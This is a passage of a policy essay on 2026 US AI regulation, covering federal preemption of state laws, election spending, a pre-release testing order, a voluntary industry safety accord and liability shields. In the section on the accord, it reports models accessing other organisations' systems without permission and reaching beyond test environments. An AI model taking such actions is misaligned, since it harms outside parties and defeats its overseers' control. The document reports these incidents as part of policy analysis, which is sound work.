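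The new preemption clause won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it "narrower" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no further action by September. Like Cruz's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

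### Are fifty sets of rules unworkable?

The word "patchwork" appears in most arguments for preemption. Lehane used it in 2025, and Representative Scott Peters promised that the FRONTIER Act would replace "a fifty-state patchwork". The word can refer to laws that conflict, so that obeying one means breaking another, or to laws that only overlap, so that a company can obey both but has to do some of the work twice.

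The frontier laws overlap. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, and the most urgent ones within 24, meets both California's and New York's deadlines. It can also write one safety framework that covers both states' requirements. It still has to send reports to two offices and have lawyers check two different sets of definitions. CSIS found that states disagree on key definitions and on which companies to cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft would have changed the meaning of "critical safety incident" again, though a federal definition would at least have replaced the others.

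To use invented but plausible numbers, if complying with each state's law took five full-time employees at $300,000 each, a company would spend $1.5 million a year per state. For a company with $500 million in revenue, three such laws would cost 0.9 percent of revenue, and fifty would cost 15 percent if none of the work carried over between states. In practice most of it would carry over, and the biggest developers earn far more than $500 million. The argument about overlapping laws is therefore weak against the few frontier laws that states have passed. It would become reasonable if dozens of states wrote their own versions independently, but so far they have copied each other a good deal.

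State laws on the use of AI vary more than the frontier laws, which are already fairly similar. An employer with offices in several states may face different rules on automated hiring, and a chatbot company may have to give different warnings to users in different states. Yet the June draft would have displaced the frontier laws and left the laws on use in place. If Congress had been mainly worried about the patchwork of state laws, it would have started with the laws on use.

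Lawfare's essay makes a better argument for national rules. Laboratories don't train a separate version of their leading model for each state, because a training run can cost billions of dollars. If California dictated how a company trained its model, Texans would get the same model without any vote on California's rules. This is a problem for democracy as well as for companies. State laws could also conflict directly if one state required developers to adjust their models to reduce racial disparities and another prohibited it.

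SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly avoid this problem, because they require disclosure and don't specify how to train a model. Their effect in Texas is that people there can also read the published safety frameworks. A narrow federal law could bar states from dictating the content of training but still let them require disclosure. That would address the concern raised in Lawfare with much less harm to the public than a bar on all state laws about AI development.

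### Do state laws slow developers down?

The evidence that state laws delay AI developers is weak. The trade-association survey of American developers that Kraus cited doesn't separate delays caused by state laws from those caused by federal or foreign ones. It also covers ordinary developers, most of whom are too small to be subject to SB 53's main duties. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) puts spending on AI governance at $227 million, but companies would do some of that work without any state law, and the sum is small compared with the cost of leading models.

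Europe saw a clear case of regulatory delay in 2024, when Meta said it would withhold a new model from the European Union because of the regulatory environment there. No frontier developer is known to have withheld a model from California because of SB 53. Bullock mentions that Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026, three months after the law took effect. This doesn't settle whether SB 53 slowed developers, because most of them are based in California and could hardly avoid selling there, and nobody can observe how quickly they would have moved without the law. But supporters of preemption have yet to name a frontier model that SB 53 held back.

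Supporters could reply that the danger lies in future state laws. SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law, and a later governor might sign something stricter. That is a reason for Congress to write a national standard before the states diverge, as Obernolte and Trahan tried to do, but a poor reason to remove state laws first and hope that a standard follows.

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

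Lehane argues in his submission that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He says American developers would pay to comply while Chinese competitors ignored the laws, and he calls the resulting advantage "regulatory arbitrage". He cites R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that the American lead was small and shrinking.

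The point about enforcement is partly right. California could fine a Chinese company that did business there, but would struggle to collect from one that only released its model for download. R1, however, is poor evidence that state regulation helps China. When DeepSeek released it, no American state had a frontier safety law in force, so something else had narrowed the gap. Lehane lists other Chinese advantages unrelated to state regulation, including the government's ability to direct money and energy to AI and its influence over countries that need infrastructure.

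Chinese developers are regulated too. Since 2023 China has required security assessments for many generative AI services offered to its public, and has made companies control what those services produce. These duties are more intrusive than SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework. An American company exempted from SB 53 would save only the cost of its paperwork, and would still have to meet the EU's rules for general-purpose models if it sold them in Europe.

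The argument would be much stronger against a law that limited training or delayed releases by months, since such a delay could matter in a close race. But Congress would then need to weigh the lost time against the danger of releasing a model too early. Some state requirements may also help the United States compete. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and the theft of an American model would help China more than the time American developers spend on compliance paperwork.

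### The industry's election spending

With Congress divided, both sides of the debate over AI regulation put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that can raise unlimited sums, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of a large venture capital firm, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By April, the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

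A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit that opposes efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). That position leaves room for preemption if the federal safeguards are adequate. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's political arm. The two camps are closer than their advertising suggests. Both accept some guardrails and overlap on protecting children, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

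The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose the law's aims.

Winning the seat may never have been the main purpose of the spending. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little influence and that the money was largely a message to other candidates. If so, the message was confusing, because Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had defied the White House, attacked the industry's money in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

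By autumn the networks had become cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", lost. Stan reports that AI groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

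The results show that the industry's money couldn't reliably protect its political allies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Public First went too far in calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, which suggests that they lost mainly because they were Republicans in a bad year for the party. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day, but people can object to noise and higher electricity bills without having a view on whether Congress should override SB 53.

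### Preemption after the election

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed AI regulation, but any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. He hopes this disagreement will produce a modest federal law.

A stalemate seems at least as likely, and it would favour the states. SB 53 is in force and the RAISE Act takes effect in January, so opponents of preemption only have to block bills, while its supporters have to pass one. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change this, because a voluntary promise doesn't override state law.

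House members who want stricter rules could instead write a federal floor, which would set minimum duties for every developer and leave stricter state laws in place. Many American environmental and consumer laws work this way. A floor would protect people in states that have passed no AI laws, and it would answer Carson's objection that the June draft stopped states from responding to new dangers. But it would give companies little of the uniformity they want, since California could still add duties, and Trump would have little reason to sign it. Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

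As a compromise, Congress could set one national definition of a frontier developer, one incident form and one deadline, and let states add duties only on matters the federal law did not cover. This would spare companies most of the duplicated paperwork they complain about, and states could still act on a danger that Congress had missed.

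## Voluntary commitments in place of binding federal rules

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, the Trump administration tried to manage the most capable models without a new federal law. In June 2026 it invited frontier developers to let the government test their models before release, and in September it persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord. Both were voluntary. Supporters argue that developers understand their models better than any regulator and have their own reasons to keep them safe. Critics reply that a company can drop such a promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

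### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump repealed many of the Biden administration's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office, but by 2026 his administration wanted to see new models early. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

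Trump extended this approach on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They could also work with officials to pick "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, that would get early access too.

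The 30 days end when the model is released to those partners, not to the public, so the government could see a model well over a month before ordinary customers do. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

The order covers only a narrow range of dangers. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon could fall outside it. The order also doesn't provide for what happens if officials find a model too dangerous to release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told CGTN (2026) that the order was a step in the right direction but that the government needed the power to block such releases. The Next Web pointed out that companies racing to ship a product can opt out, and those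 companies probably most need a check.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the policy too, but told O'Brien (2026) that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### Export controls and informal power

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Yet on June 12, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

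The two actions don't formally contradict each other. The disclaimer applies only to the section of the order that sets up the voluntary framework, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Export control is one of the strongest of these. The government can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A company with customers and staff from many countries may find it easier to withdraw a product than to work out who can still use it.

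The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already warned that the June order was voluntary in form but had mandatory implications. Such power can be harder on a company than a statute. A developer can read in California's SB 53 what it must publish, when it must report an incident and how large the fine could be. Before June 12, Anthropic could not have learned from any published rule which capability would lead to the loss of its two best products, or for how long. The 2018 export-control statute also exempts most decisions made under it from public comment and the usual court review.

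The one real advantage of informal power is speed. If officials learn that a new model can hack into hospitals, they need to act within days, and Congress can't pass a law that quickly. But a statute can grant an emergency power in advance, with a published standard for using it, a time limit and a right of appeal.

Richard Epstein warned that companies dependent on officials' goodwill will hesitate to criticise them, and that concern applies here too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman", so people will wonder whether Commerce would have treated a friendlier company the same way. The description isn't evidence of retaliation, but a published standard would make that suspicion much easier to test.

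The administration has kept its framework secret. Officials reviewed a draft with major developers at the White House on August 4, and Fortune (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

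Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure. A small laboratory needs to know how long a review takes and how to challenge the result, and publishing that information would not help attackers.

### Do developers know best?

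Trump argued for the accord on the grounds that AI companies should police themselves. The strongest version of this argument is that developers see their models' failures first, employ most of the people who understand them, and can change a safeguard in days. Governments are slower. The technical standards for the EU's AI Act, for example, were late.

Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned", and a bank won't keep paying for a model that leaks its customers' data. This incentive works best when the customer is at risk. A customer has much less reason to care whether the model might break into a stranger's computer or help someone else make a weapon.

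Knowing about a danger also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the expertise it needed but didn't act on it. A regulator could have helped without knowing more than OpenAI's staff, by making their warnings harder to ignore.

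Airlines and drug companies also know their products better than their regulators do. That is a good reason to consult them on the rules and to make them do much of the testing, but it doesn't show that penalties are unnecessary.

Other dangerous industries have tried self-regulation, with mixed results. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects and grades plants. It is widely considered a success, but a federal regulator that could shut plants down backed it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which followed the Bhopal disaster, had no such backing in its early years. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that American companies in the programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it. Membership may have given companies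 an easy way to look responsible.

AI developers share one incentive with the nuclear operators, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But many nuclear operators were local monopolies that lost little by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company that delays by a few months can lose its lead.

### What the companies signed

The accord followed several incidents in which AI models got out of control during testing. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

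On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a one-page document with Trump. Its formal title, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

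1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
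4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible, and large banks organise their risk management in much the same way. Its weakness is the phrase "operating as intended". The auditor checks whether a company's controls do what the company designed them to do, not whether they are good enough. Suppose a developer decides to test once a year whether its models can help with biological weapons, and does so. The auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even if the developer releases a new model every two months. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have closed this gap by having auditors judge the safety framework itself.

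None of the four layers includes a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or hold back its release. The company has to fix "issues", but it largely decides what counts as one.

The companies also choose their own auditors. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts, had an outside auditor and an audit committee on its board. In 2000 it paid the auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Congress responded by restricting the other work that auditors could sell to their clients and creating a body to inspect the auditors, and the accord has no equivalent of either measure.

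The independence of the board committee will vary too. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee with the authority to delay releases since 2024, so something like the accord's fourth layer already existed when the company's executives apparently dismissed the staff warnings. A committee can act only on warnings that reach it, and the accord partly addresses this by having the auditors and internal teams report to the committee as well as to management.

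The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which raises antitrust questions. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined similar White House commitments in 2023, did not sign. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Smith presented Microsoft's own proposals for safety across the industry two weeks later.

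The people involved disagreed about what the accord was for. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei also called it a start, but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

### If a signatory breaks the accord

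The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump could criticise the company or deny it government contracts, but he could do either without an accord, and he could also decide to overlook the breach.

Other laws may make the promise partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, and a company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would be taking a similar risk. If the company sold shares to the public, misled investors might also sue. In both cases the offence would be the false statement, so a company that openly announced it was leaving the accord would probably not be liable.

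California's SB 53 offers a better route, because a large developer that wrote the accord's four layers into its safety framework under the law could be fined for ignoring them. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than one-millionth of the roughly $1.4 trillion at which investors reportedly valued OpenAI in September. A fine that small would matter mainly because a public finding that the company broke the law would embarrass it.

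### The binding alternatives in Congress

Cruz blocked an AI bill from Warner in the Senate on the day of the signing. He says he wants a federal law, and he had been negotiating a separate safety bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled, and that Cruz told them he was frustrated by the lack of a bipartisan agreement. He has also said that a federal standard would have to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", so he would probably require any deal to include preemption.

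In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own outline for a law. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a much larger role for government than the accord or California's law provides.

| | September 2026 accord | California's SB 53 | Cantwell's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | Each company, with shared standards to follow | Each large developer, on topics the law lists | A federal standards agency, NIST |
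| Who checks | An internal team and an outside auditor | The company, which must explain how it uses outside assessors | Government and outside testers, plus independent auditors |
| Who hears about serious incidents | The board committee | The state | The report's recipient is undecided, but reporting is compulsory |
| What the public sees | No publication duty in the four layers | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Potential risks and what the developer is doing about them |
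| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Undecided, but possibly civil or criminal |

The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it calls for an outside auditor and California doesn't require developers to hire one. A company that fully honoured the accord might therefore face closer scrutiny than the state can demand, although the audit results would go to the company's own board.

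Cantwell's outline would fix the main weakness in the accord's audits, because auditors would compare a company with a federal standard instead of its own intentions. The government would also test models continuously and oversee those with dangerous capabilities more strictly. This would cost a lot and require experts whom the government may struggle to hire. The outline isn't yet a bill, and a committee aide said that the enforcement provisions would emerge from negotiations.

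Supporters of the accord can fairly reply that, unlike these federal rules, it already exists. Companies can start hiring auditors now, and Congress could later use what they learn to write laws. But Congress could also use the accord as an excuse to delay legislation.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 President Biden announced the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which seven developers accepted and nine more joined later. The developers promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do.

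Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI did best, with 83 percent of the available points, but the average company earned about half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average of 17 percent.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company could lose points for a promise it had kept in private. That matters most for security, because nobody wants a developer to publish its defences in detail. But the wide gap between OpenAI's score and the average shows that companies could disclose much more than most did. A promise gives outsiders little reason to trust a company if they can't tell whether it has been kept.

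High scores can also mislead. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the time, noted that the companies may already have been following most of the commitments. A promise to continue an existing practice is easy to keep, and keeping it doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows how a voluntary commitment can fail. Google published the safety document for the model, then its most capable, only weeks after the release. It said the first version was experimental. Its 2023 commitment to publish such documents covered "significant" public releases, so Google could argue that it had kept the commitment, even though people were already using the model.

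OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a new safety team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in 2024 that the team never received that share. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

Companies have also kept some demanding promises. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would give real help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, so it applied the stricter protections its policy required. OpenAI did something similar two months later with its ChatGPT agent. These measures took work and probably annoyed some legitimate users, but both companies still released their products on schedule. Neither case tested whether a developer would hold back a model that its competitors could match.

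### Anthropic's promise to pause

In a policy adopted in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic promised regular public reports on its models' risks instead.

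Kaplan's reasoning is hard to dismiss. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors didn't, the world might get equally dangerous models from companies that took less care, and Anthropic would lose the money and influence it uses to promote safety. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it in practice.

But the race began before 2026. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made its promise, and the promise was valuable because it would apply even when stopping was expensive. OpenAI had already weakened its own policy in April 2025, allowing itself to relax some safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without similar protections. If every company's caution depends on the others', the least careful company can set the standard for all of them.

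The best argument against relying on self-regulation is that competition can undermine voluntary commitments even when companies make them honestly. Suppose two developers would each prefer to spend three months making a model safer, provided the other did the same. If either fears losing customers to the other during those months, both will release early. A voluntary promise doesn't remove that fear, because either company can withdraw at any time, but a law that applies to both does, at least for developers within its reach.

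SB 53 wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause, because it lets a developer weaken its own framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Only a law with its own minimum standard could have done so. But if legislators set that standard badly, the law could block safe models, which is a reason to involve developers in setting it.

### Compliance with the accord so far

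There is little public evidence yet of whether the six companies are complying with the September accord. Accounts of its terms mention no deadline for hiring an auditor, so a company that has not hired one may still be complying. They also mention no duty to publish the auditor's findings or report them to the government.

Each company could still reveal a good deal with little effort by naming its auditor and the directors on its committee. It could also disclose how many problems the auditor found and how many remain unfixed, without helping hackers. Trump has said he plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If he creates it, the board could ask all six companies for the same information and publish their answers side by side.

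## Limits on developers' legal liability

If a regulator waives a rule or a company drops a voluntary promise, lawsuits by people the product has harmed may be the main remaining check on the developer. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would preserve such lawsuits. But in 2025 and 2026, legislators in Congress, California and Illinois proposed shielding developers from some of them. Supporters argue that unpredictable lawsuits keep useful products off the market, and that legal protection can reward good practice. Opponents reply that injured people would bear the loss.

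### How liability affects spending on safety

Someone injured by an AI product will usually bring one of two kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, they must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In a product liability claim, they must prove that the product was defective, for example because it had a dangerous design or lacked a warning, but they don't always have to prove that anyone was careless. The two overlap because courts often judge a design by asking whether the company could reasonably have made it safer.

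Both kinds of claim give a company a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a developer can spend $3 million on extra testing that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The testing prevents $10 million of expected damage, so a developer liable for all the damage gains $7 million by testing. If the law caps damages at $200 million, testing reduces the developer's expected liability by only $2 million, for a net loss of $1 million. With full immunity, the developer loses all $3 million.

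Real companies also worry about their reputations, and courts don't always make the right party pay. Bankruptcy works like a cap on liability, because a developer with $200 million in assets can't pay $1 billion even if the law requires it.

### Three proposed shields

The table shows California's SB 813 as it stood in March 2025, before legislators removed its liability shield. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

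| | RISE Act (Congress) | SB 813 (California) | SB 3444 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for protection | The developer publishes documents about the model and keeps them current | A private body approved by the state certifies the model or application | The developer publishes a safety protocol and a report, and follows the protocol before release |
| Harms covered | Errors by AI that a licensed professional uses to serve a client | Personal injury and property damage | Certain catastrophes with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
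| If the developer was reckless | It loses protection | It keeps protection, unless the misconduct was intentional | It loses protection |
| Outcome | No recorded action after introduction | Became law without the shield | Never left committee |

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. Under the bill, if a radiologist used an AI model that missed a tumour, the patient could still sue the radiologist for relying on the model carelessly, but could not sue the developer, even if the developer had tested the model badly.

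Senator Cynthia Lummis said her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). That's true, since the bill wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives medical advice directly to the public, and it preserves claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. But the protection is broad where it applies. It covers false outputs that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, which is close to the definition of negligence. It also covers a product's failure to do what it "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing". If a model couldn't read scans as advertised, its developer would be protected unless the developer had been reckless or had known the claim was false.

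The wording also seems to stop the radiologist from suing the developer, so the radiologist's insurer might have to pay for a fault in the software. One argument for this is that the radiologist knows the patient and decides when to trust the tool. Similarly, American courts usually don't require a drug company to warn patients about a side effect if it has adequately warned their doctors. But a single radiologist may never notice a fault that affects one scan in 5,000, while the developer could find it and fix it for everyone.

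The disclosure requirements are the best part of the bill. Developers would have to describe a model's training data, tests and limitations, and also release the standing instructions the model receives, any written principles used to train it, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. They could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. This is more disclosure than SB 53 requires, and it would help a hospital choose between products.

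AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill's planned effective date, December 1, 2025, passed a year ago.

### SB 813 and private certifiers

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally let the state's attorney general appoint private organisations to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone, certification would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, pointed out that the defence would also have protected companies that use AI. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but still puts cars that use it on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the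 company or the software's developer.

Certifiers would have competed for developers' business, so each would have had a reason to be lenient. An organisation applying to be a certifier would also have audited its own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

The AI industry didn't want the bill either. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. Vague terms make a liability shield less useful to developers, because they can't tell what they must do to qualify. The trade group TechNet thought the certifiers would hear too little from industry.

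McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. The presumption would have changed much less than it seems to, because someone suing for negligence already has to prove a lack of care. By January 2026 the bill's provisions, as listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), no longer included any liability protection.

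Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must develop criteria by 2028 for approving AI auditors, but no company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. California's trial lawyers had made a similar argument a year earlier, telling legislators that courts could already take good safety practices into account.

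### The Illinois bill on catastrophic harm

OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described this as a shift for the company, which had mostly opposed restrictive bills.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have covered models that exceeded SB 53's computing threshold or cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill would have protected their developers from liability for "critical harms" caused when a model helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or when it acts without meaningful human involvement and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

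The threshold of 100 victims has the strange result that a deadlier attack can leave families unable to sue. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone kill 99 people with a nerve agent, and nobody else is hurt. The families can sue the developer, but none of them could if the attack had killed one more person.

A limit on liability is easier to defend if the claims would otherwise destroy a useful company. But the Illinois liability shield would have applied once damage reached $1 billion, which is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's reported value in September.

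The conditions were also easy to meet. Each developer would have written its own safety protocol, which had to cover a list of topics but didn't have to meet any minimum standard, and could have redacted proprietary information. It would have had to follow the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so a developer that promised to monitor for dangerous uses could have kept its protection even if it stopped a month after launch. A developer that reasonably expected a new model to be no riskier than one it had already evaluated could have skipped the paperwork.

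In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, which didn't cover smaller harms or reckless developers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, made a better criticism, telling Munis that the law typically doesn't consider a company's state of mind when the company does something highly dangerous. For instance, a company that blasts rock with explosives generally pays for the damage however careful it was. Courts haven't settled whether the same rule applies to releasing a powerful AI model, but the Illinois bill would have held developers to a far more lenient standard.

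The bill never left committee, according to its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 contains no liability shield like the one OpenAI wanted, but according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*, it doesn't let injured people sue either.

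### Does liability keep useful products off the market?

The RISE Act's findings claim that unclear liability "impedes the responsible integration" of AI into professional work. The bill does not name any product delayed by fear of lawsuits.

The argument for limiting liability is stronger when most of a product's benefits go to people other than its developer. Suppose a diagnostic tool brings $50 million of benefits a year, of which the developer earns $10 million, and the tool's mistakes cause $15 million of harm. Society is $35 million better off with the tool, but a developer that paid for all the harm would lose $5 million a year and withdraw the tool. The developer could raise its price, since hospitals and patients benefit so much, but that won't work if most of the benefits go to people who aren't paying.

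Something similar happened with vaccines. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it. In 1986, Congress limited the lawsuits and created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. None of the three AI proposals included a similar fund.

Such a retreat is less evident in AI. The largest developers have kept releasing general-purpose chatbots while defending lawsuits over deaths. A small company might still decide not to build a medical tool because a single verdict could ruin it, and the public wouldn't know what it had missed. But this is a reason to make insurance available to small companies, not to shield the richest ones from liability.

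### Does a shield reward good practice?

If a developer publishes a list of its model's failures, anyone who later sues can use the list to prove that the developer knew about them. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to write less down. Legal protection that depends on disclosure removes this worry, and it can also make voluntary standards more attractive. McNerney made the second argument for SB 813's original version, under which companies could voluntarily seek certification and get legal protection in return.

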